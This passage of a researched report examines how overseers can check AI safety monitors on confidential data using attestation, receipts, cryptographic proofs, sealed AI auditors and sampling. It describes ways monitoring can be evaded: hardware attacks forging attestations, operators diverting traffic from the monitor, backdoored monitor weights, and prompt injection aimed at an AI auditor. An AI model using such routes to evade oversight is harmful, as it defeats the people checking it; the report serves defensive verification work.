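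Of the four, WhatsApp's service is the closest to the subject here because it contains a monitor. Inside a TEE, a model called the Output Guard checks whether the summaries comply with Meta's standards. The service uses AMD and Nvidia chips, so Meta does not vouch for its own hardware. But Trail of Bits found that the service's attestations lacked the fresh random number, so an attacker who once extracted a key from a server could have kept using the old attestation indefinitely. Another flaw would have let a malicious server give each user a different encryption key and so work out who had sent what. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as a high-severity problem, because changing one instruction could be enough to create a backdoor. Meta fixed the stale attestations and had made partial progress on reproducible builds by late 2025.

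Google has released neither programs nor source code for Private AI Compute, its equivalent service. It has published a summary of a review by the security firm NCC Group, which found several problems in the attestation and a timing weakness that might reveal users' identities under some conditions. NCC Group judged that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose the data. That exception is important for an overseer whose job includes checking the operator. *OpenPcc* contradicts itself on whether a separate party vouches for Google's hardware. Its comparison table indicates that one does, but its text says that Google vouches for itself. The text is more convincing because, although AMD makes some of the processors, Google makes the AI chips and issues the certificates for them.

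OpenAI began piloting Private Inference with a few business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product runs models in "attested confidential environments" and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. The Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the product is in alpha. Neither account mentions a public log, published software or an outside audit.

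The two accounts also leave open whether the safety monitor runs inside the attested environment. 凤凰网 lists Private Safety Processing as a separate component, and OpenAI's August preview of that component describes automated review and customer-held keys but does not mention attestation. A customer might therefore be able to verify the model that answers the clerk but have to trust OpenAI about the software that monitors the clerk. OpenAI has at least considered attesting monitors too, since Tetali's talk proposes using remote attestation to support safety guardrails.

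| System | Who makes the hardware | Software open to outsiders | Published outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple; Nvidia chips in the new Siri | Images in a public log, some source code | Researchers' findings, such as Sentry's |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia | Logged hashes; builds not fully reproducible in late 2025 | Two audit reports |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | None | Summary of one review |
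| OpenAI Private Inference | Not stated | None reported | None reported |

### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used cheap hardware to defeat TEEs. Each attack required opening the server to place a small circuit, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a circuit costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses after the machine had passed its startup checks. The researchers could read and change protected data on SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, and defeat attestation on AMD's. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost under $1,000 and only observed the encrypted memory traffic. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. From these repetitions, the researchers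 recovered the secret key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer memory and to current Intel and AMD designs, and the stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips.

WireTap and TEE.fail are worse for an overseer than an attack that only exposes some data, because they can let an operator steal a signing key. The operator could then run an unapproved monitor on an ordinary computer and send the bank a forged statement that version 7 is running in a TEE. The bank's key server would find the signature valid and release the decryption key.

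Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to prevent physical attacks, and Nvidia's stated protections also exclude sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank worried about a hacker in another country, or about a cloud employee who has a password but cannot enter the server room. It is a problem for an overseer who suspects the operator, because the operator may own the building and have physical access to the servers. On Bedrock, Anthropic's staff presumably cannot open Amazon's servers, but some of Amazon's staff can. Much therefore depends on who has custody of the machines and whether they would gain anything from running the wrong monitor.

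Physical checks on the hardware help. Apple takes X-ray and optical images of its circuit boards during manufacture and compares samples from deployed servers with reference images. An overseer could also keep a register of the individual processors in a guarded building and reject attestations from any other chip. Without this register, someone could use a key stolen from one second-hand server to sign attestations for monitors running anywhere.

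Some attacks work without opening the server. StackWarp, an attack that researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany published in January 2026, exploits a hardware bug in AMD's processors. It let someone who controlled a server's host software interfere remotely with a protected virtual machine. AMD fixed the bug by updating its microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a chip works. *OpenPcc* cites an attack from the same year in which researchers stole access tokens for Apple Intelligence, the service that Private Cloud Compute supports. Companies can often fix such flaws with an update, but removing deterministic memory encryption will probably take new chips. Developers continue to build on the hardware they have. For example, *OpenPcc*, published about eight months after TEE.fail, runs on Intel's current TEE and Nvidia's H100.

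Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of chip-based checks for treaties between rival states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They find that security features inside chips offer more insight into what the chips are doing than any other method they consider, but that these features face "severe security challenges", including suppliers whom one side distrusts. They recommend several independent layers of verification, so that inspectors would still have other checks if a chip's security were broken.

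### Traffic that never reaches the monitor

If the hardware is sound, attestation can confirm that version 7 is running, but not that it works well. The result would be the same whether version 7 catches 90 of the month's 100 harmful sessions or nine, and whether or not somebody trained a hidden trigger into its weights. An operator could also pass attestation while sending the monitor only half the traffic.

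A receipt for each session narrows that gap. After screening a session, the monitor signs a record inside the TEE containing a hash of the text, the time, a serial number and a hash of the monitor's software. The text's hash should include a random value known only to the bank, since otherwise someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it. The bank keeps the receipt with the session in its own records. Phala already returns a signed receipt with every response, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation. Those receipts cover the model's answers, but a monitor could issue receipts in the same way.

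The simplest test is to compare totals. If the bank's gateway logged 1,000,000 sessions and the monitor issued 950,000 receipts, 50,000 sessions went unscreened. But an operator could hide this by feeding the monitor 50,000 invented sessions to bring the total back to a million. The bank therefore has to match receipts to individual sessions, though it can check a random sample instead of all of them. If 1% of sessions had no valid receipt, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

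That works if the bank wants screening. A front company that bought access in order to attack somebody would accept answers without receipts and never report a missing one. For such customers, the check has to be on the model's side. The software that serves the model can hold back each answer until it has a valid receipt from the monitor, and attestation can cover that software too. An unscreened answer then cannot leave the attested machine unless there is a bug or a physical attack.

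An operator could run a second copy of the model with no monitor, and the first copy's attestations and receipts would still be valid. Baker and colleagues separate the problem of showing that there are no undeclared uses of AI chips from that of checking that declared uses comply with the rules. To detect undeclared uses, they consider devices that intercept data passing between chips, and power meters that show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. They list several unsolved problems, including how to confirm from intercepted data that a group of chips ran only the workload its owner declared. A regulator looking at a single AI company might do better to start with its invoices. Companies usually charge for use, so the company would need to explain any gap between the tokens it billed and the tokens the monitor screened.

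Monitors that compare sessions over several days are also vulnerable because they read earlier sessions from storage outside the TEE. Whoever controls that storage, which is the customer under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can withhold some sessions or supply an old copy. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an old copy still decrypts correctly. If each receipt also contained the hash of the previous one, the monitor could detect a missing session from the break in the chain, provided it had a trustworthy record of the latest receipt. The host also controls the network and could discard an outgoing alert. If alerts had serial numbers, the recipient would notice a discarded one when the next arrived. A signed daily message giving the latest number would reveal the gap even if no further alert followed.

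### Nuclear inspectors and the information barrier

Arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, an inspector may need to confirm that a closed container holds one. Radiation measurements can show this, but they also reveal design details that the state will not disclose. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only a green or red light.

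The host country worries that the device might store or transmit the secret data. The inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light for a fake. So each side wants to supply the device and keep the other away from it.

In the UK–Norway Initiative, a research project that began in 2007, the two countries designed an information barrier together, using simple electronics that both could examine. They also proposed choosing units at random. Suppose they build ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host had rigged one device, there would be a one in ten chance that the inspector picked it for the measurement. If the host had rigged two or more, the inspector would take at least one of them home. The inspector cannot examine the device that measured the warhead, since it may contain secrets,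 but the other nine are good evidence about it. An overseer of a monitor could similarly take servers at random from the operator's stock and examine them in a laboratory before they had processed any data.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a way to check a warhead without the detectors ever recording its design. Neutrons pass through the object to an array of detectors behind it. If a genuine warhead would let 3,000 neutrons reach a particular detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000, the host secretly preloads that detector with 2,000 counts. The host preloads every other detector with the number it needs to reach the same total. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a uniform pattern that contains nothing about the design. If material is missing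 or out of place, some totals will differ from the agreed number.

A host could try to load the detectors with counts that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares several sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the object being inspected and which to use on a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Counts chosen for the fake would give the wrong totals on the reference. With two sets and one fake, the host would escape detection half the time. Over ten independent rounds, it would escape about once in a thousand times.

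Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, and Philippe and colleagues (2016) later demonstrated it with arrangements of metal cubes. The method still requires a genuine reference warhead, which the inspector might obtain by choosing one at random from deployed missiles. For a monitor, the reference is the version that the overseer tested, so even a perfect match provides only as much assurance as those tests did.

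## Running an audit on data that never leaves its owner

Attestation and receipts can establish that version 7 of the monitor screened the bank's sessions, but the overseer still has to find out how often it was wrong. The bank will not send an auditor a copy of its sessions, so the test has to run on them without giving the auditor access. The bank could run the auditor's program on its own machines, or the parties could compute on scrambled fragments of the sessions that none of them can read. The operator could also supply a mathematical proof of what the monitor did, or an AI model in a sealed environment could read the sessions for the auditor. These methods differ mainly in cost and in whom the overseer has to trust.

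### Sending the auditor's program to the bank

In remote execution, the bank loads its sessions and the monitor's verdicts onto a server it controls. It also prepares mock data with the same columns but invented contents. The auditor downloads the mock data, writes a program that works on it, and submits the program to the bank. Someone at the bank reads the program. If it would reveal nothing improper, they run it on the real sessions and release the result. An auditor might ask how many flags the bank's security team dismissed last month in each alert category, and get back a dozen counts.

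OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares remote execution with older arrangements. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, researchers with special sworn status leave their electronics outside, do their analysis on a secure computer, and receive the results only after staff have reviewed them. A company can spare outside researchers the travel by building a programming interface, but they can then ask only the questions its builders anticipated. With remote execution, the auditor can ask any question the data holder is willing to approve.

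OpenMined develops PySyft, free software for this kind of audit. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, governments and online platforms agreed to study whether recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist material, which led to an early trial of PySyft. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, OpenMined installed the software at LinkedIn and DailyMotion, and four outside researchers queried logs of how users interacted with recommendations. The software added noise to the results to protect individual users, and the trial ended in November 2023. The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". A trial with four researchers at two willing platforms is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the case study also says that PySyft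 was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

A later trial was closer to a safety audit. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes how the UK AI Safety Institute evaluated an Anthropic model on a biology dataset without showing Anthropic the dataset or seeing the model's weights. But the institute owned the dataset and could read it, so it didn't face the main difficulty of auditing a monitor on a bank's sessions, which is that the auditor can't read the data.

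The auditor has to trust the bank a great deal. The bank decides which programs run, and the auditor cannot tell whether a number came from the real sessions or from an edited copy. The bank may also refuse a question because the answer would embarrass it, so the auditor should probably publish a list of refusals. The bank takes a risk too, since a malicious program could hide the text of a session in what looks like a count. Somebody has to read each program closely enough to notice, and that person's time is probably the largest expense. OpenMined is working on letting auditors keep their code private as well. That would suit an auditor who doesn't want to reveal what it is looking for, but the bank could no longer read the code before running it, which is its simplest safeguard.

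The program may miscount if real sessions contain something that the mock sessions lack, such as two languages mixed in one message. The auditor cannot look at the real sessions to find out why.

In medicine, researchers use a form of remote execution called federated evaluation, which runs the same test at many sites and pools only the scores. MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, lets each hospital run a packaged model on its own patients' scans and return the results. A regulator could have 40 banks test version 7 in the same way. One bank might have confirmed only five harmful sessions in a year, too few to tell whether a monitor that caught four of them is excellent or poor. Forty such banks would have 200 between them, enough for a useful estimate. Hospitals have a large advantage over banks, however, because doctors can mark the tumours on the scans, so each site has the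 correct answers.

### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three banks want to know the total number of harmful sessions the monitor missed, but none will reveal its own count. Bank A found 12 missed sessions, Bank B found 7 and Bank C found 20. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum. Each bank splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to its count under this rule, keeps one share, and sends one to each of the other two banks.

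| | Held by Bank A | Held by Bank B | Held by Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Bank A's 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| Shares of Bank B's 7 | 30 | 52 | 25 |
| Shares of Bank C's 20 | 64 | 9 | 47 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 39 | 42 | 58 |

Each bank then announces the sum of its column. The three announcements add up to 139, and the last two digits, 39, are the correct total. Bank A has seen one share of Bank B's figure, but a single share could belong to any figure from 0 to 99. Secret sharing does not hide what the total reveals. If Banks A and B pooled their figures, they could subtract 12 and 7 from 39 and learn that Bank C found 20.

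Adding shared numbers takes little communication because each party can do most of the work alone. Multiplying them usually requires the parties to exchange messages, and a neural network does many multiplications. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training a small image network under a protocol that tolerates cheating might require the parties to exchange 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000 in network fees.

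Simple counting remains practical. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), by xD, a team at the US Census Bureau, describes a demonstration that uses Google's open-source protocol Private Join and Compute. Suppose an agency has built a model but doesn't know its subjects' demographic groups, which the Census Bureau does know. The agency lists its subjects, with a 1 beside each person the model judged correctly and a 0 beside the rest. The bureau lists the people in one group. The protocol reveals N, the number of people on both lists, and gives the agency K, the number of those people the model judged correctly, without revealing to either side who they are. The model's accuracy for that group is K/N, so if 400 people are on both lists and the model was right about 340, its accuracy is 85%. The agency repeats this for each group and compares the results. xD has so far run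 the demonstration only on public data.

The same protocol could measure a monitor's recall. The bank would supply the identifiers of sessions that its investigators had confirmed as harmful. Whoever keeps the monitor's log would supply the identifiers of all sessions, with a 1 beside each one the monitor flagged. K/N would then be the share of confirmed harmful sessions that the monitor caught. But if the investigators look only at sessions that the monitor flagged, K/N will be 100% no matter how many harmful sessions it missed.

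These protocols let each party keep its data private, but each still has to trust that the others entered true data. In xD's example, the agency that built the model also supplies the column of ones and zeros. It could fill the column with ones, and the protocol would compute an accuracy of 100%.

### Proofs about what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To use one here, the operator first publishes a commitment to version 7's weights, which is a fingerprint mixed with a secret random number. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but it would no longer match if the operator changed them. The bank likewise publishes a commitment to its sessions. A computer then runs the monitor and produces a proof of a statement such as "the committed monitor raised 1,090 flags on the committed sessions". Anyone can check the proof without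 seeing the weights or the sessions.

The overseer has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, not the chip maker, the operator or the bank. But the computer that produces the proof needs both the weights and the sessions in readable form. The proof hides them from the overseer, but it doesn't hide the bank's sessions from the operator or the operator's weights from the bank. If neither company may see the other's secrets, they still need a TEE or secure multiparty computation to produce the proof.

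Until recently, the method was practical only for small models. ZKAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, worked on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a small recommender. At the classifier's full image size, proving a single training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision, but checking the proof took only about 10 milliseconds. Once a company had proved that it trained the committed model, outsiders could ask it to compute something about that model and prove the answer. For example, someone who suspected a platform of burying an item could ask where the recommender ranked it. An answer to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while one to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The most expensive audit, which required training the recommender twice to see how a change would have affected its recommendations,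 cost $8,456. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data.

*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model meets a fairness standard across a whole test set. For a model made of 100 small decision trees and a test set of 10,000 records with ten features each, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and two seconds to check. An activation monitor can be about as simple as that model. But it reads the internal states of a large language model, so an overseer would also want proof that those states were genuine, which requires proving the language model's computation too.

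Language models were much harder. The 2024 system zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

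Two systems made that judgement out of date in November. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about six cents. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve mainly as a way for users to check that nobody has secretly swapped the model they are talking to.

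| Work | Model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2 | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds |
| zkLLM, as timed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | One run | 388 seconds |
| Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | One run | Under 25 seconds |
| Masserova and colleagues | 100 decision trees | 10,000 records | 42 seconds |
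| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | A run over 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick | One token chosen after reading 1,024 | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg warns that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and that proofs can also expose prompts to whoever checks them. Sable in its present form is therefore unsuitable for a bank's sessions. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token. That would be too little for a long answer, but it might be enough for a monitor that reads a session and replies "flag" or "pass". Its 1,024-token window is a more serious limit, because one session with an AI agent can be a hundred times longer.

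Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving a model's output takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model without a proof. Proving the verdicts on 10,000 short sessions would take roughly 26 hours on one Nvidia H100, at the speed Solberg quotes for FlashProve of about 111 tokens a second. Proving them for a million would take four H100s about a month. An operator could manage that for short sessions, but probably not for long ones. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for on-demand audits, and sampling or TEEs for busy streams of data.

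Both systems prove the computation of a converted copy of the original model. Language models normally compute with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the machine handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The conversion probably wouldn't change a monitor's verdict on an obvious case, but one version might flag a borderline session that the other passes. The simplest remedy is to use the whole-number version for live monitoring too. Solberg's software for running a whole-number model generated text on large batches at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed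 version.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the live model as it is. The system records the original computation and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for normal rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and might still pass the check. Song designed those settings to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and they may be adequate for that. They would suit a monitor badly, because if it writes a 300-token explanation and then a one-word verdict, a dishonest operator needs to change only one word. Lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples per response instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much proving work, and would still allow one changed word in 300.

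### An AI auditor in a box

The methods so far can count flags and confirm computations, but they can't read sessions and judge them, which is most of what a human auditor does. An AI model could do that inside a TEE, a design sometimes called an auditor in a box. The bank and the overseer first write and sign a plan that lists the data going in, every program and prompt that will run, and exactly what may come out. The bank checks the TEE's attestation, then sends its sessions encrypted so that only the TEE can decrypt them. The AI auditor reads them and answers the questions in the plan.

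A filter written in ordinary code then releases only answers in the agreed form. If the plan allows one yes-or-no answer a week, a malfunctioning AI auditor can reveal at most one bit a week through its answers. Agreeing on the prompts also protects the bank against hidden changes to what the monitor looks for. Under an ordinary contract, somebody could rewrite the prompt to look for political opinions instead of bioweapon recipes without the bank seeing the change.

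For repeated checks, somebody has to store the sessions until the AI auditor has read them. Encrypting them with a key that only the TEE holds protects them, unless a hardware flaw exposes the stored copy. The audit costs little to run compared with a proof. The overseer pays for a language model to read the sessions, plus the few per cent that a TEE adds.

The greatest weakness is that the people under suspicion write much of what the AI auditor reads. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* contrasts grant review with ordinary safety tests inside a TEE, where the auditor chooses the hostile inputs. Because grant applicants write the text under review, the system has to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text to influence the AI that reads it. Similarly, a clerk using the bank's model for fraud could add a sentence stating that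 the compliance department has already cleared the session.

Using an open model makes this worse, because anyone can download the weights and practise on a private copy until an injection works reliably. A closed model would be harder to practise against, but both sides need to inspect the AI auditor before they trust it, and the bank might suspect a closed model of leaking information through its verdicts. For instance, its maker could have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever the data showed a certain trading strategy. One compromise would be to use five models from five makers and release only the majority's verdict, so that at least three makers would have to collude.

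The AI auditor can also lack information, such as whether the bank had authorised a test attack. The design lets a wrongly flagged party submit further evidence to the box, but a clerk who has lost access to the bank's files may not have that evidence.

A public prototype can run example plans on real confidential hardware, but it is not ready for regular use. Its design assumes the model classifies normal sessions correctly, and an overseer would have to test that assumption.

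### Fixing the data before choosing the sample

Each of these methods can produce a correct answer about the wrong data. The bank could delete ten embarrassing sessions before loading the rest onto its server. The operator could pick 1,000 sessions that version 7 handles well and truthfully prove that it made no mistakes on them. Knowing the test in advance is enough to cheat. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model that scored over 99% on the audit's data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

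The remedy is to require commitments before anyone chooses which sessions to test. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) uses commitments to show an auditor that the queries under audit are genuine. Here, the operator would commit to version 7 of the monitor, and the bank would commit to each day's complete log at the end of the day. If the bank later altered or removed a session, the log would no longer match its commitment.

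Neither side should control the choice of session, so they can generate the randomness together, as *AudiFair* does to produce its test data. Suppose the log holds a million sessions. The bank picks a secret number, say 640,112, and the auditor picks 795,300. Each publishes a commitment to its number, and then both reveal their numbers. The sum is 1,435,412, and its last six digits select session 435,412. Neither side could control the result, because each had fixed its number before seeing the other's. A party that dislikes the outcome might refuse to reveal its number, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

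This prevents anyone from picking convenient sessions from the log, but it doesn't show that the log was complete when the bank committed to it. Signed receipts from the monitor help reveal deletions, since a deleted session would leave an unmatched receipt. However, a customer who is an attacker can do the harmful work through a different account that no auditor knows about. Random selection can also miss harmful sessions because they are rare. If 100 sessions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them.

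### Who supplies the correct answers

Suppose the log is complete, the sample is random, and a proof shows that version 7 of the monitor flagged three of the sample's 1,000 sessions. To find the monitor's errors, somebody still has to judge which of the 1,000 were harmful. Cryptography can show that nobody changed a label after committing to it, but not that the label was correct.

The successful trials mostly avoided this difficulty. The audits run with ZKAudit, such as checking where a recommender ranked an item, need no human judgement. xD's protocol starts from a column in which somebody has already marked each prediction right or wrong. By contrast, whether a clerk's session was an attempted fraud may depend on the policy, the clerk's instructions and what happened next.

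The bank's investigators can judge that better than most people, but they work for an interested party. Paying them to label a random sample, including sessions the monitor passed, would at least show them more than its flags. If they commit to their labels before learning the monitor's verdicts, they can't adjust the labels to match, though they could still label everything harmless.

An AI auditor has no job at the bank to protect, and it can label far more sessions than people can. But it also makes mistakes, which the overseer has to measure and correct for. If it shares an underlying model with the monitor, the two may overlook the same things. They could agree on 999 of the 1,000 sessions because both are accurate, or because neither recognises a fraud conducted in a dialect that was rare in their training data.

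## Estimating missed cases and false alarms without reading the data

An overseer can learn a good deal about a monitor's errors from counts alone, provided that someone allowed to read the sessions labels them honestly. At the bank, its own investigators label a random sample and send the overseer only the totals. The method works much better for false alarms than for missed cases, because every false alarm is among the month's 1,090 flags, while the missed cases are scattered through nearly a million sessions the monitor didn't flag.

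### Sampling the flags

Suppose a program picks 200 of the 1,090 flags at random, and the investigators judge 16 of them harmful. The monitor's precision is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the sample) of roughly 5% to 13%. At ten minutes a session, labelling the sample takes 33 hours, while labelling every flag would take about 180 hours and remove the sampling error.

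Labelling errors are a bigger worry than the sample size, because the bank's own team may dismiss real incidents and an AI company's reviewer may mistake an authorised test for an attack. Suppose the investigators wrongly dismiss four of the 16 harmful sessions. The estimated precision falls to 6%, and the estimated number of correct flags that month falls from 87 to 65. The overseer would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because a precision of 6% is well within the range that chance would produce.

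Even honest investigators will probably start dismissing flags out of habit if they know that the monitor flagged every session they review and they have found eleven false alarms for each real case. It helps to mix in some sessions that the monitor passed and a few whose correct label the overseer already knows, without saying which are which. A second investigator can label the same sessions independently, and the rate of disagreement roughly indicates how reliable the labels are. These checks don't help much if the bank has told both investigators what to find.

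### Error figures from Europe's message scanning

The EU exemption that allows providers to scan private messages requires them to report how often their technology is wrong. The European Commission's November 2025 report compiles their answers for 2023 and 2024, but each company decided for itself what to count.

| Provider | What it counted as an error | Divided by | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
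| Google | Flags that human reviewers did not confirm | All automatic flags | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | Content restored and account actions reversed | All content acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| LinkedIn | Account restrictions reversed | Appeals | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Yubo, a social app | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action | All such flags | 20% | 13% |
| Microsoft | No ratio given | | | |

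Google's method is closest to sampling the flags, since somebody looked at what the software had flagged. But Google's figures cover only hash-matching against known images. Yubo's software had to judge new images and conversations, which is much harder, so Yubo's higher figure doesn't show that its software is worse.

Meta in effect relied on its users' appeals to identify its mistakes. In 2023, users appealed against action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600, or 0.32% of the 3.6 million items it had acted on. Dividing by the number of appeals instead, as LinkedIn did, would have given 4.6%. Neither figure is the share of Meta's flags that were wrong, because some people with a good case never appeal. The European Commission warned in its first report, in December 2023, that reversals on appeal do not necessarily match the statistical definition of false positives. It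 adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the providers did not use it for their 2024 figures, arguing that it had arrived too late.

The Commission also made a mistake in its second report, where it wrote that customers can set a classifier from Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The monitor in the million-session example has the same false positive rate, but its precision is 8%. With a recall of 90%, both of the Commission's figures could be true only if about one item in ten were abusive. Microsoft identified abuse material in 0.00027% of the items it processed, or fewer than three in a million.

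The comparison of error ratios contains no miss rates. Google told the Commission that it monitors recall, but the report gives no figure for it. The Commission said that the data could not settle whether the derogation was proportionate, but still found "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The derogation lapsed on 3 April 2026. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026), a Danish news report, reports that most of the members of the European Parliament who voted on 9 July opposed renewing it, but they fell short of the 360 votes needed to block it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the EU renewed it on 23 July and that it now runs until 2028.

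### Sampling what the monitor passed

To estimate missed cases directly, the bank's investigators would have to label sessions that the monitor did not flag. The example has 998,910 such sessions, of which ten are harmful. Suppose the investigators read 3,000 of them at random and find none harmful.

That result rules out very little. If 0.1% of the unflagged sessions were harmful, each one drawn would have a 99.9% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 3,000 were harmless would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So an overseer can exclude only rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This follows the rule of three, by which the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n if a random sample of n items contains no cases. Here the bound allows about 1,000 missed sessions. The monitor caught 90, so its recall could be as low as 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%.

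| Unflagged sessions read, none harmful | Missed sessions still possible | Lowest recall still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 30,000 | About 100 | 47% |
| 300,000 | About 10 | 90% |

By this rule, ruling out more than ten misses takes a sample of about 300,000 sessions. (The exact number is nearer 240,000 because the sample is a large share of the whole stream.) At five minutes a session, reviewing 300,000 sessions would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working for a year to check one month. Even then, the overseer could rule out more than ten misses only if the reviewers found none. The monitor in the example misses ten sessions, so a sample of 300,000 would typically contain three of them. After finding three, the overseer could conclude only that the monitor missed no more than about 25 sessions, which means its recall is at least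 78%.

The bank would also have let its investigators read 300,000 private sessions, nearly all of them innocent. Regardless of the cost, many banks would refuse to do that for the sake of their customers and staff.

Pooling several months or banks spreads the work, but it reduces the total only if the overseer accepts an average across them. If the monitor changed halfway through the period, that average would not describe either version.

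### Document review in American lawsuits

American courts have relied on this kind of sampling for years in lawsuits where one side cannot see the other's files. A company being sued must hand over the relevant documents. It often has millions of records, so software ranks them by likely relevance, and lawyers read only those near the top. The opponent never sees the rest, which may include relevant documents that the software missed.

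Lawyers call the rejected documents the null set, and they call the share of those documents that is relevant elusion. The federal ruling in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* explains that the parties can estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the null set. The court ordered such a sample at the plaintiffs' request.

In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case against chicken producers, the federal district court in northern Illinois set rules for searching the companies' files. eDiscovery Today's *Validation Protocol in In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2025) describes them as one of the most detailed validation protocols that a court has endorsed. Where software has excluded documents from human review, the final check uses 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that reviewers read and marked irrelevant,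 and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert on the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

Suppose a company has a million documents, with these results:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 60,000 | 475 of 500 | 57,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 140,000 | 10 of 500 | 2,800 |
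| Software excluded | 800,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 8,000 |

The search found 57,000 of an estimated 67,800 relevant documents, a recall of 84%. Under the order, an estimated recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. The company therefore has to hand over any relevant documents first found in the sample, unless they are privileged. This lets the opponent read some of the missed documents, which an overseer of the bank's monitor couldn't do with only totals.

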